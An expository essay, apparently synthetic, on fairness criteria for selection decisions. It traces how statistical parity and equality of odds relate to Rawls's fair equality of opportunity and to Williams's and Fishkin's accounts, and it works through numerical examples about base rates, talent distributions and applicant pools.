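# Statistical parity, equality of odds and the assumption that talent is equally distributed across groups

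## Equal opportunity and the two statistical criteria

Statistical parity and equality of odds are two criteria for judging whether a selection procedure, such as a company's hiring or a bank's lending, treats groups fairly. Under statistical parity, every group has the same success rate. For example, if 30 per cent of the men who apply get the job, 30 per cent of the women who apply get it too. Under equality of odds, men who would do the job well have the same chance of getting it as women who would do it well, and men who would do it badly have the same chance as women who would do it badly. Computer scientists use the two criteria mostly to check automated decisions, but they apply equally to decisions made by human interviewers.

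Some researchers have also read the formulas as expressing an older political ideal, equality of opportunity, particularly the American philosopher John Rawls's version of it. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, pointed out that this reading assumes talent and motivation are equally distributed among groups. Talent here means native talent, the potential a person has at birth. Motivation means a person's willingness to develop and use that talent.

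### Formal equality of opportunity and the warrior society

Equality of opportunity is an ideal for societies in which some positions are better than others. It opposes caste, in which children inherit their parents' rank, but it does not oppose ranks themselves. The most modest version, *formal equality of opportunity*, requires that positions be open to all and go to the best qualified, however they became qualified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Equality of Opportunity*, this requires an employer in a labour market to advertise the job, accept applications from anyone, judge them on their merits and make the offer to the most qualified applicant. Hiring a nephew for being a nephew breaks this rule, and so does choosing by lottery, at least when the employer could have told the better applicants from the worse. The old slogan for this ideal, "careers open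 to talents", can mislead, because "talents" here means skills that people already have when they apply.

The standard illustration of its limits comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Idea of Equality* (1962, reprinted 2005). He imagined a society that attaches great prestige to a class of warriors, whose duties demand physical strength. The warriors have always come from certain wealthy families. Reformers open the places to anyone through a competition, but the wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because everyone else is too poor to eat properly and therefore too weak to win. When the reformers complain, the wealthy reply that the competition excludes people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just unfortunate that the poor are weak.

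The wealthy are right by the formal definition, since anyone can enter, strength is relevant to the work, and the strongest win. Williams still thought their reply feeble, because everybody knows that poverty leads to undernourishment and undernourishment to weakness, and the society could do something about the poverty. He asked that grounds of selection be relevant and that people from all sections of society have an equal chance of satisfying them. An allocation falls short when its results are disproportionate between sections because of a disadvantage that reform could remove.

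A "section of society" in that definition has to be identified by something other than the ground of exclusion, such as poverty, that happens to go along with it. If the weak counted as a section, every contest would fail the test, since every contest excludes the people who lack whatever it rewards. Williams's real case was the eleven-plus, the examination that selected English children for grammar schools at the age of eleven, and in which success rose with social class. Suppose Smith and Jones sit the same paper, Smith after a favourable upbringing and Jones after an unfavourable one that somebody could have improved. Williams argued that marking both papers by the same standard does not give the two children equal opportunity, because curable conditions are part of what society has done to the children and not part of the children themselves.

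This test compares groups, but a gap between rich and poor counts against the contest only if a removable disadvantage causes it. Williams thought environment explained a good part of the eleven-plus results. He did not say that it must explain every unequal result, and he left open what to make of differences that would remain after all the reforms.

### Rawls's fair equality of opportunity

The Stanford entry describes reforms the warrior society could make, such as handing out food supplements, paying for poor children to attend military academies and sending a coach to every village. At some point, the complaint that only the rich have a chance becomes less convincing. But rich parents can still hire private fencing tutors, and families with horses can still teach their children to ride. If the reforms continued until such advantages disappeared entirely, the society would have what Rawls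 called *fair equality of opportunity*.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls writes that people "at the same level of talent and ability", and equally willing to use it, should have "the same prospects of success", whatever their "initial place in the social system". He argues that free markets alone will not achieve this, and that they need a framework of institutions that prevents excessive accumulations of property and includes a school system designed to even out class barriers.

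Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity compares individuals. It requires that two children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, even if one comes from a rich family and the other from a poor one. It does not require equal prospects for children whose talents differ. Rawls assumes "that there is a distribution of natural assets" without describing how talent is spread across classes, races or sexes. He says that prospects should be roughly equal in all sectors of society, but only for people with similar motivation and endowment. A society could therefore fully satisfy the principle while one class held a disproportionately large share of the good positions, provided that a larger proportion of that class's children had the talent and the wish for them. Whether this is true of any real class is a factual question that the principle does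 not settle.

People most often apply the statistical criteria to groups defined by race or sex, whereas Rawls's "initial place in the social system" is mainly a place in the class structure. The Stanford entry notes that his 2001 restatement covers only the social class into which a person is born. *A Theory of Justice* does discuss race and sex elsewhere, as fixed characteristics that become starting places in life when a society bases unequal basic rights on them.

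Rawls distinguishes two kinds of luck. He calls the chance distribution of native talent the natural lottery, and the circumstances into which a child is born social fortune. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) calls the second kind the social lottery. Fair equality of opportunity is meant to cancel only the effects of the social lottery. The natural lottery still affects who ends up where, and Rawls was not content with that, since he thought its outcome just as "arbitrary from a moral perspective". His remedy is a separate rule, the difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they improve the prospects of the least advantaged. In his view, the natural distribution itself is neither just nor unjust, and justice concerns what institutions do with it.

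Rawls's principle compares people with the same talent and the same motivation, but motivation is harder to treat as a given than talent. Rawls conceded that even the willingness to make an effort depends on happy family and social circumstances, and that society can carry out the principle only imperfectly as long as some form of the family exists. If a girl stops trying because nobody around her expects her to succeed, then on a literal reading she is less motivated, and the principle gives her no claim to the prospects of a girl who kept trying. The principle can therefore still let social background affect people's prospects through their motivation.

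### Selection as prediction

Rawls was writing about how a whole society should arrange its schools and markets. An employer choosing among applicants has a smaller task, which statisticians treat as a prediction problem. The employer wants to predict an outcome it cannot yet see, such as whether an applicant would meet her sales targets. This outcome, once recorded, is the *true label*. Applicants with a positive true label are called qualified, and the rest unqualified. The employer predicts the label from what it can see, such as a CV and an interview, and selects the applicants with a favourable prediction. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that this set-up assumes the decision does not alter the outcome. A school violates this assumption if it predicts which pupils will drop out and then helps them.

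Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and everyone's true label eventually becomes known, including the labels of those the employer rejected.

| | Group A, selected | Group A, rejected | Group B, selected | Group B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Unqualified | 8 | 32 | 14 | 56 |
| All applicants | 56 | 44 | 38 | 62 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

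- The success rate among applicants is the share whom the employer selects: 56 per cent in group A and 38 per cent in group B.
- The base rate is the share of applicants who are qualified: 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B.
- The true positive rate is the share selected among the qualified: 48 of 60 in A and 24 of 30 in B, which is 80 per cent in both.
- The false positive rate is the share selected among the unqualified: 8 of 40 in A and 14 of 70 in B, which is 20 per cent in both.

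The success rate depends on whether it is calculated among applicants or among all members of a group. If the 100 applicants from A came from a group of 1,000 people and the 100 from B came from a group of 2,000, the success rate among all members would be 5.6 per cent in A and 1.9 per cent in B, a much wider relative gap than the one among applicants.

Write G for the group, Y for the true label (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and D for the decision (1 if selected, 0 if rejected). *Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity or independence, is the condition

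Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B).

The bar means "given that", so the condition states that the chance of selection is the same in both groups. The employer in the table fails it, with 56 per cent against 38. *Equality of odds*, also known as equalized odds or separation, is the condition

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The two sides are the true positive rates when y = 1 and the false positive rates when y = 0. The employer meets this condition exactly.

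The same decisions can satisfy equality of odds but violate statistical parity because a group's success rate depends on its base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. The success rate is base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for B. The employer accepts qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified applicants, but a larger share of B's applicants are unqualified. If the base rate had been 45 per cent in both groups, both success rates would have been 47 per cent, and the employer would have satisfied both criteria.

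Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equality of odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as an improvement on statistical parity. They objected that an employer can satisfy statistical parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. For example, an employer could select 50 qualified people from A and 50 people at random from B, of whom about 15 would be qualified, and the selection rates would match. They noted that this can happen without malice when the employer has little data on one of the groups. They also objected that statistical parity rules out perfect prediction. An employer who selected exactly the 60 qualified people in A and the 30 in B would violate it, but would meet equality of odds, with true positive rates of 100 per cent and false positive rates of zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues thought that such a predictor could hardly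 count as discriminatory. That judgement depends on the label "qualified" being accurate.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes a case in which families in one group steer their most talented children towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while families in the rest of the population do the reverse. An organisation looking for talent, but unaware of these customs, recruits people with a background in economics. It can satisfy statistical parity by selecting at the same rate from both groups, yet choose the more talented people from one and the less talented from the other.

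Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. If the employer in the table selected 7 unqualified people from B instead of 14, it would still meet this criterion but would no longer meet equality of odds. They reasoned that people who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, even if the chances of those who will default differ between groups. The name can be confused with Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, but *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) suggests that his principle is closer to a form of demographic parity, provided that opportunities have actually become equal beforehand.

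All of these criteria need only the eight counts in the body of the table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the applicants' group, label and decision. The counts do not separately record that Smith went to a good school and Jones to a bad one. Williams would have wanted to know whether a removable disadvantage explains the difference between 60 qualified applicants and 30, but nobody could find that out from the counts.

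### From potential to decision

To find where such a difference comes from, we have to look at what happened before anyone applied. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) divides the path from birth to selection into four stages, using hiring for a sales job as an example. Suppose Smith and Jones apply for the job.

*Potential* is what Smith and Jones were born with, for example equally quick minds and equally outgoing dispositions. *Developed ability* is how good each of them is at selling when the company is hiring. By then, family, school, university and internships have shaped their skills, and Smith may sell better than Jones. The *record* is what the company can inspect, such as CVs, motivation letters and impressions from an interview. If Jones learned to sell on a market stall and her CV doesn't mention it, she will seem further behind Smith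 on the record than she is. The *decision* is the offer or the rejection, and a prejudiced manager can treat two people differently at this stage even if their records are identical.

In the technical literature, these stages are called the potential, construct, observed and decision spaces. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) introduced the last three, and Hertweck and colleagues added the potential space before them, citing Rawls's view that native endowments are mere potential until social conditions bring them out. Motivation acts between stages, most of all between potential and developed ability, where it helps determine how much of a talent a person develops.

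The warrior society fits the same scheme. Its four stages are the strength a child would reach on a proper diet, the strength she has on the day of the competition, her result and her admission to the warrior class. Formal equality of opportunity covers the path from developed ability to decision, and the warrior contest satisfies it. The harm occurs earlier, between potential and developed ability, which Rawls's principle also covers.

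Statistical parity compares groups only on the decision. Equality of odds compares the decision with the true label, which someone recorded. Neither formula has a term for potential, so deriving either one from Rawls's principle requires a premise about how potential is distributed. The inference that Arif Khan and colleagues described in 2021 has two premises: talent and motivation have the same distribution in every group, and they alone decide a contest. The conclusion is that every group should have the same success rate.

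## From Rawls's principle to the two formulas

Economists wrote Rawls's principle as an equation before computer scientists did, because they wanted to measure how equal opportunities were in real countries. They sort the influences on a person's success into categories. *Circumstances* are the influences that a society regards as unfair, such as the father's occupation, and *effort* covers those it regards as fair. Even a good ear for music counts as effort if people think musicians may fairly profit from it. Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, added a third category, luck, for chance events that may affect how people do as long as they favour no background over another. For example, finding a job is partly a matter of chance, and they think equality of opportunity probably does not require removing that chance, provided that it does not depend on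 ethnic origin.

Let F(y | c, e) be the distribution of an outcome y, such as income, among people with circumstances c and effort e. Equality of opportunity holds when

F(y | c, e) = F(y | c′, e)

for every two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e. Take everybody at one level of effort and sort them by their fathers' occupations. If 10 per cent of the doctors' children end up with high incomes, 10 per cent of the labourers' children should too, and the same goes for every other level of income. Two people with the same effort can still end up far apart, through luck.

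Lefranc and colleagues left the question of what counts as effort in the equation to moral and political debate. They noted that if effort includes talent and ability, the result is Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Someone who thinks native talent is as undeserved as rich parents would count it as a circumstance instead, and the same equation would then require equal prospects for people of unequal talent. They applied their approach to French household surveys from 1979 to 2000, with the father's occupation as the circumstance, and found that inequality of opportunity tended to fall. Their work compares the incomes of whole populations and doesn't examine decisions by employers or banks.

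### Applying the equation to predictions

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, adapted the equation to selection by prediction. They replaced effort with *effort-based utility*, which is what a person should receive based on the factors she is accountable for. In their running example, a model sets salaries, and the effort-based utility is the salary that an employee's education and experience merit. The *actual utility* is what she gets from the decision. Her *advantage* is the actual utility minus the effort-based utility. If her education and experience merit 40,000 euros and the model gives her 45,000, her advantage is 5,000.

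They wanted to equalise the advantage because every predictive model makes mistakes, some of which help people and some of which harm them. They thought that people with the same merit should have the same chance of each kind of mistake, whatever their group. Like the economists, they took no position on which factors a person is responsible for.

In their notation the advantage is U = A − D, where A is actual utility and D is effort-based utility. To keep A for the group and D for the decision, write V for the actual utility and M for the effort-based utility, or merit. Then U = V − M, and the economists' condition becomes

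Pr(U = u | G = A, M = m) = Pr(U = u | G = B, M = m), for every u and m.

Among people with equal merit, the advantage has the same distribution in both groups. Heidari and colleagues call this Rawlsian equality of opportunity. They acknowledged that Rawls lets talent affect people's prospects even though nobody is responsible for their talent, so they counted talent towards merit. For V they used the decision itself, which is 1 for a selected person and 0 for a rejected one. The resulting criterion then depends on M.

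Suppose first that a person's merit is her true label, M = Y, so qualified applicants have merit 1 and unqualified applicants have merit 0. A qualified applicant's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 if the employer selects her and 0 − 1 = −1 if it rejects her. The condition requires the share of qualified applicants with an advantage of 0, which is the true positive rate, to be the same in both groups. An unqualified applicant's advantage is 1 if the employer selects her and 0 if it doesn't. The condition also requires the share of unqualified applicants with an advantage of 1, which is the false positive rate, to be the same in both groups. These two requirements together are equality of odds. Conversely, equality of odds implies the condition, because the two rates determine the whole distribution of advantage at each level of merit.

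The employer in the earlier table passes this test, because its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups.

Now suppose that everyone has the same merit, say M = 1. Comparing people of equal merit then means comparing all of group A with all of group B. Selected applicants have an advantage of 0 and rejected ones have −1, so the share of a group with an advantage of 0 is its success rate. The condition therefore requires equal success rates, which is statistical parity. The same employer fails it, with rates of 56 and 38 per cent. Choosing another constant would not change this, since with M = 0 selected applicants would have an advantage of 1 and the condition would still compare the same two percentages.

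Subtracting merit has no effect on either proof, because the condition only compares people with the same M, and subtracting the same number from all of them cannot create or remove a difference between groups. The two criteria come from different choices of whom to compare. Heidari and colleagues obtained further criteria from other choices, and one more from a model that ranks people within their own group.

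### What the two choices assert

Deriving equality of odds this way assumes that people with the same true label deserve the same. Heidari and colleagues warned that this can be false, since labels at best reflect the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have tainted. Their own definition does little to guard against this problem. They wrote that merit must not be affected by features a person is not responsible for, and concluded that it may depend only on the remaining features and the label. But the label can depend on upbringing. If Jones sells less than Smith because she went to a worse school, the formula treats her lower sales as lower merit.

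Statistical parity requires assuming that everybody is equally deserving, within groups as well as between them. The best applicant from group A would then deserve the job no more than the worst applicant from that group, and an employer who believed this would have no reason to interview anyone. This is a strange reading of Rawls, because his principle is about people with the same talent and motivation, and the assumption leaves both out. In a footnote, Heidari and colleagues allowed that statistical parity can also be understood as equality of outcomes, which seems the more natural description.

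Their example is a society that regards all patients as equally deserving of proper clinical examination. An invasive test has a value of 1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, and going without the test has the opposite values. They concluded that black and white patients with the disease should have the same chance of getting the test, and that those without it should have the same chance of avoiding it, which is equality of odds. Their proof for statistical parity doesn't apply here because it assumes that selection benefits everyone selected, and an invasive test harms a healthy patient. So even when everyone is equally deserving, statistical parity follows only for goods that benefit everyone who gets them.

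### Equal groups instead of equal people

Arif Khan and colleagues knew this work when they wrote their 2021 paper. They agreed that equality of opportunity was the right principle but objected to replacing moral reasoning with mathematical proofs. They also described the assumption behind the two criteria differently, as an equal distribution of talent and motivation among groups. For example, each group might have 10 people in 100 with a great talent for selling, 60 with some and 30 with none, without the first 10 and the last 30 being equally deserving. This assumption would follow if everybody were equally deserving but doesn't require it, so it is weaker and much easier to believe.

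It also yields less. It needs the second premise that talent and motivation alone decide the contest, and no employer observes either directly. Lefranc and colleagues proved a general version of the inference, that equal opportunity and equally distributed effort together imply equal outcomes across backgrounds, and used a small example to show that the converse fails.

The example has two backgrounds, two levels of effort and four equally common outcomes, numbered 1 to 4. In the first background, low effort leads to outcome 1 or 2 and high effort to 3 or 4. In the second, low effort leads to 1 or 3 and high effort to 2 or 4. Outcomes 3 and 4 represent getting a good job. Half the people from each background get one, so statistical parity holds. But a hard worker from the first background is certain to get a good job, while a hard worker from the second has a 50% chance. Rawls's principle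 rules this out, and nobody could detect it from the two groups' success rates.

The 2021 claim also covers both criteria, but the argument supports only statistical parity, because it ends in equal success rates, which equality of odds does not require. The two criteria can conflict even when talent is equally distributed. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in each group have a talent for selling, and all are equally motivated. Group A has good schools, and all 50 talented people become qualified salespeople, along with 25 of the others. Group B has bad schools, and only 25 of the talented people and none of the others become qualified.

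| | Contest decided on talent: A | Contest decided on talent: B | Contest decided on qualification: A | Contest decided on qualification: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 67% (50 of 75) | 100% (25 of 25) | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% (0 of 25) | 33% (25 of 75) | 0% | 0% |

A contest decided on talent satisfies statistical parity but violates equality of odds, while a contest decided on qualification satisfies equality of odds but violates statistical parity. If the Rawlsian contest is the one that ignores unequal schooling, as the 2021 argument supposes, then equality of odds is not a formula for it. The derivation of equality of odds by Heidari and colleagues requires the label to reflect desert, but it uses no premise about how talent is distributed across groups.

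In 2021, Arif Khan and colleagues described the contest on talent and motivation as computer scientists' reinterpretation of Rawls's principle. They pointed out that the principle concerns opportunities from childhood onward, which a hiring decision comes too late to provide. They also doubted that such a contest would suit anyone who had to run it, since a bank, for example, needs customers who will repay, not customers who would have repaid had they been luckier. Still, they described statistical parity and equality of odds as codifying Rawls's principle.

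### Formal-plus equality of opportunity

In 2022 Arif Khan and the same two co-authors dropped that description and rejected the claim that either criterion expresses Rawls's principle, a mistake they traced to Heidari and colleagues. They moved equality of odds to a category that the American legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity in *Bottlenecks* (2014). Their new scheme left out statistical parity.

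Formal-plus starts from a doubt about whether the test in the warrior competition is accurate. The wealthy say that their children win on merit, but Fishkin observed that this depends on the test correctly predicting who will fight well. Suppose the test is an exercise with a heavy sword, which wealthy children have practised with at home and poor children pick up for the first time on the day. After a year's training, poor recruits who scored 60 fight as well as wealthy recruits who scored 70. The test underestimates the poor by ten points, so Fishkin would "give compensatory bonus points", in this case ten. If the pass mark is 70, a poor child with 60 now gets in.

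The points are there to improve the prediction. A poor child who would still lose fights after a year's training gets none for having grown up hungry. Fishkin was clear that in Williams's story the warriors' children "really are the most likely to grow into the best adult warriors", and an accurate test would confirm it.

Arif Khan and colleagues consider a test fair in the formal-plus sense if its errors do not vary with group membership. They identified this with equality of odds, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Their real-world example is the SAT, an American college admission test, which overestimates students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates those who can't. In 2021 they had used the same example to show a failure of ordinary formal equality of opportunity.

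They also applied the distinction to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a given score was equally reliable for both groups. They read Northpointe as defending formal equality of opportunity and ProPublica as objecting on formal-plus grounds.

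This identification does not always hold, because accurate bonus points do not in general equalise the error rates. Suppose the corrected warrior test gives every candidate one of two scores. Whether rich or poor, a candidate with the high score has an 80 per cent chance of becoming a good warrior, and a candidate with the low score has a 20 per cent chance. Of 100 wealthy candidates 75 get the high score, and of 100 poor candidates 25 do, because many of the poor really are weaker. The judges admit everyone with the high score. Of the 65 wealthy candidates who would make good warriors, 60 get in, or 92 per cent. Of the 35 poor candidates who would, 20 get in, or 57 per cent.

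Now that the test doesn't underestimate the poor as a group, Fishkin's reason for bonus points no longer applies. The test still violates equality of odds, but satisfying it would mean admitting some poor candidates with worse prospects than others whom the judges turn away, or turning away some wealthy candidates with good prospects. The corrected test does meet a different criterion, *calibration*, under which a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in every group. Arif Khan and colleagues classed calibration under ordinary formal equality of opportunity, and bonus points seem to belong there too.

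The other half of their claim, that equality of odds is not Rawls's principle, is better supported. If the warrior competition selects exactly the strongest fighters, it makes no mistakes about rich or poor, so it satisfies equality of odds. Yet the warrior society is the standard example of a society that has formal equality of opportunity but violates Rawls's principle. Heidari and colleagues could reply that strength is not desert when it depends on food, so their derivation does not apply. That reply is fair, but it implies that equality of odds becomes Rawlsian only once someone has made sure that upbringing did not shape the labels.

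### A principle about a whole life

In their 2022 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues mainly objected that Heidari and colleagues had turned a principle about life prospects into a test for single decisions. Following Fishkin, they distinguished three domains: the moment of decision, the opportunities through which people develop their abilities beforehand, and the opportunities open to them over a lifetime. Formal and formal-plus equality of opportunity concern only the moment of decision, whereas Rawls's principle covers all three. They also objected that Heidari and colleagues described Rawls as measuring effort on one absolute scale for everybody. The economists support them on this point, since Lefranc and colleagues attributed the absolute view to another philosopher, Barry.

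They illustrated their own reading with a college that admits students on one test score. Alice's group has much lower scores than Bob's, but Alice and Bob are at the same percentile of their own groups. The Rawlsian college admits both and gives Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because she would otherwise have to work much harder than Bob to do well and would enter the next contest behind him.

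The argument here still assumes that talent is equally distributed. Arif Khan and colleagues stipulate that the gap in scores comes from circumstances and not from any innate difference, and they count Alice and Bob as equally talented because they share a percentile. Sharing a percentile implies equal talent only if talent has the same distribution in both groups. Similarly, they treat a group's base rate as a proxy for its life chances, but unequal base rates are evidence of unequal chances only if the groups would otherwise have done equally well. The assumption linked Rawls to a formula in 2021, whereas in 2022 the college needs it to identify who is equally talented and so to apply the principle at all.

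The 2022 reading is closer to what Rawls meant. His principle is about schools, property and the family, and a firm could satisfy statistical parity among its applicants every year while most poor children never got as far as applying. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) also moves away from single decisions. It draws on Fishkin's idea of bottlenecks, the narrow places in a society that people must pass through to reach many opportunities, and argues that a system with severe bottlenecks often infringes equal opportunity even when the decisions themselves are legitimate.

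But the 2021 inference holds if it is about a society. If talent and motivation have the same distribution in every class, and Rawls's principle holds for everyone's life prospects, then about the same share of each class should reach good positions. A large gap would show that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which. It would not follow that any particular employer should close the gap in its own hiring.

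### Later mappings

Researchers still disagree about which ideal statistical parity expresses. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) assigned it to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, only because of choices they are responsible for. They reported that Heidari and colleagues agreed, although Heidari and colleagues had classed it as Rawlsian, and that two other surveys had linked it to plain egalitarianism. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects it with the liberal idea of equal treatment, and objects that it demands equal outcomes even when one group has much better prospects of achieving the outcome.

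Kuppler and colleagues found the link between the criteria and theories of justice generally weak. Suppose an agency gives training to job seekers it expects to stay unemployed. If employers discriminate against women, women are more likely to stay unemployed and so need more training. Statistical parity would still have the agency predict unemployment for the same share of men and women, and so give both the same share of places. Kuppler and colleagues would rather the agency predict accurately and then decide openly who should get help. They thought equality of odds does apply equality of opportunity, but wrongly applies it to prediction mistakes. It allows more mistakes about qualified people than about unqualified people, as long as each group has the same error rates, and they saw no reason why anyone should be entitled to fewer mistakes than anyone else.

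Equality of odds has kept more of its standing. The 2026 paper still cites Heidari and colleagues as the moral grounding for equal true positive rates, but two of those four, Loi and Heidari, have since proposed a more cautious version with Herlitz. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies inequality have the same expected benefit, whichever socially important group they belong to. Unlike the earlier paper, it does not subtract merit from utility or present the result as Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Instead, it borrows his idea of an imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, which aims at an independently defined right result and sometimes misses it.

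On this account, fairness requires equality of odds only when the decision itself is the benefit and the true label is what justifies giving it to some people and not others. Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that pays cash to keep children in school. If justice means paying exactly the children who would otherwise drop out, then "would drop out" is both the label and the justification, and two such children of different races should have the same chance of getting the money. They concede that real data may never contain a label that fits this well. They also accept that a lottery always passes their test, however many undeserving people win. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, so it also satisfies statistical parity and equality of odds.

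All of these mappings turn a principle about individuals into a formula about group averages. The philosopher Sune Holm argued that a family of criteria that includes equality of odds applies a principle of John Broome's, on which people with equally strong claims to a good should have equal chances of it. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, replied that Broome's principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, which these criteria do not equalise. If the true positive rate is 80 per cent in both groups, every qualified applicant may have an 80 per cent chance of selection, or four in five may be certain of selection while the fifth has no chance. One of these patterns may also hold in group A and the other in group B. Rawls's principle also compares individuals, so the objection applies to the Rawlsian reading too.

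## When equal talent gives equal success rates, and when it does not

An average connects the prospects of individuals, which Rawls's principle is about, with the success rate of a group. Write t for a person's talent and w for her motivation. Let p(t, w) be the chance that somebody with this talent and motivation gets the position, and let f(t, w | A) be the share of group A's members who have them. Group A's success rate is

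R(A) = Σ p(t, w) × f(t, w | A),

where the sum runs over every combination of talent and motivation. Group B's success rate is the same sum with B's shares. If the shares are identical, the sums are identical too, and that is the whole proof of the inference that Arif Khan and colleagues described.

The chances can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the proof leaves room for luck. They may fall when more people compete for the same places, as long as they fall alike for both groups. But they must not depend on the group, either directly or through something like schooling that differs between the groups. If they do, and talent and motivation are still equally distributed, then

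R(A) − R(B) = Σ [p(t, w | A) − p(t, w | B)] × f(t, w).

The gap between the groups' success rates is then the average gap between people with the same talent and motivation in different groups. In the earlier example of good and bad schools, where a contest was decided on qualification, a talented person's chance of success was 100 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, and an untalented person's was 50 per cent in A and zero in B. The average gap is 50 percentage points, the same as the gap between the two groups' success rates.

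This formula makes the assumption attractive because we can count winners but can't observe any one person's chance of winning. If talent and motivation are equally distributed, a gap in the counts shows that some people's chances depended on something other than talent and motivation.

"Equally distributed" has to mean that each combination of talent and motivation makes up the same share of every group. It isn't enough for the groups to be equally talented and equally motivated overall. In the next table, half of each group is talented and half is motivated, but in group A the talented people are more likely than the others to be motivated, perhaps because teachers there encourage children who show promise.

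| | Chance of winning | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented and motivated | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Talented only | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Motivated only | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 40% | 25% |

A's success rate is 26 per cent and B's is 20 per cent, although everybody with the same talent and motivation has the same chance. The gap would disappear if talent and motivation each added a fixed amount to the chance of winning. With chances of 40, 20, 20 and 0 per cent, for example, both groups would have a success rate of 20 per cent. Most contests that matter are probably more like the table, because talent is of little use without motivation, as with a violinist who never practises.

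### Averages, spreads and tails

Suppose that a contest accepts everyone whose talent exceeds a cut-off, and that talent follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. We measure talent in standard deviations, so that group B has an average of 0 and about two thirds of its members lie between −1 and 1. Let group A's average be 0.2. This difference is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from A would be more talented 56 per cent of the time.

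The table shows the share of each group that gets in. It also covers a case in which the averages are equal but talent in A is slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Cut-off | B | A, average 0.2 higher | Ratio to B | A, same average, spread 1.1 | Ratio to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 1.2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 1.3 | 18.2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 | 3.5% | 1.5 |
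| 3 | 0.135% | 0.256% | 1.9 | 0.319% | 2.4 |

When A has the higher average, the ratio of A's success rate to B's grows as the cut-off rises, because A's curve is e^(0.2x − 0.02) times as high as B's at talent x, and this multiple rises with x. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, from 5.3 points at a cut-off of 1 to 0.12 points at a cut-off of 3. A more selective contest is therefore more unequal as measured by the ratio of success rates, but less unequal as measured by the difference between them.

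Unequal spread is easier to overlook, because people who say that two groups are equally talented usually have the averages in mind, and here the averages are the same. At a cut-off equal to the average, both groups succeed at the same rate. At a cut-off far above it, many more people succeed in the group with the wider spread, because that group has more people at both extremes. At a cut-off of −1, its success rate is slightly lower, at 82 per cent against 84 per cent for the other group.

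These numbers are invented and assume a contest that measures talent perfectly. A less accurate contest makes the difference between the groups smaller. If half the variance in scores were noise, A's lead of 0.2 would be only 0.14 standard deviations of the score. At a cut-off two standard deviations of the score above B's average, the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.6.

### Applicants and everyone else

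Equal talent in the population doesn't imply equal talent among applicants. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, 200 of them talented, and employers hire every talented applicant and nobody else. The table compares group A with three versions of group B that differ only in who applies.

| | Talented applicants | Other applicants | Success rate among applicants | Success rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
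| Group A | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Group B, more untalented applicants | 100 | 300 | 25% | 10% |
| Group B, half as many applicants | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Group B, talented applicants only | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5% |

If more untalented people apply from group B than from group A, the employer violates statistical parity among applicants, even though talented people from both groups are equally likely to get a job. If half as many people apply from B as from A, the employer satisfies statistical parity among applicants, but a talented person from B is only half as likely to get a job as a talented person from A. If only talented people from B apply, the contest seems to favour B when judged by applicants alone, even though B gets half as many jobs as A.

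Arif Khan and colleagues wrote that each "sub-population" should have the same success rate, but "sub-population" could mean a group's applicants or all its members. The proof holds for all members, and for applicants only if those from the two groups have the same mix of talent and motivation.

If talented people from B don't apply because they don't want the job, motivation is unequal and the assumption behind the inference is false. If they want the job but can't afford to travel to the interview, or expect to be rejected, the assumption may be true and the problem is that they have less opportunity. An employer's files would look the same in both cases.

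### A noisier test for one group

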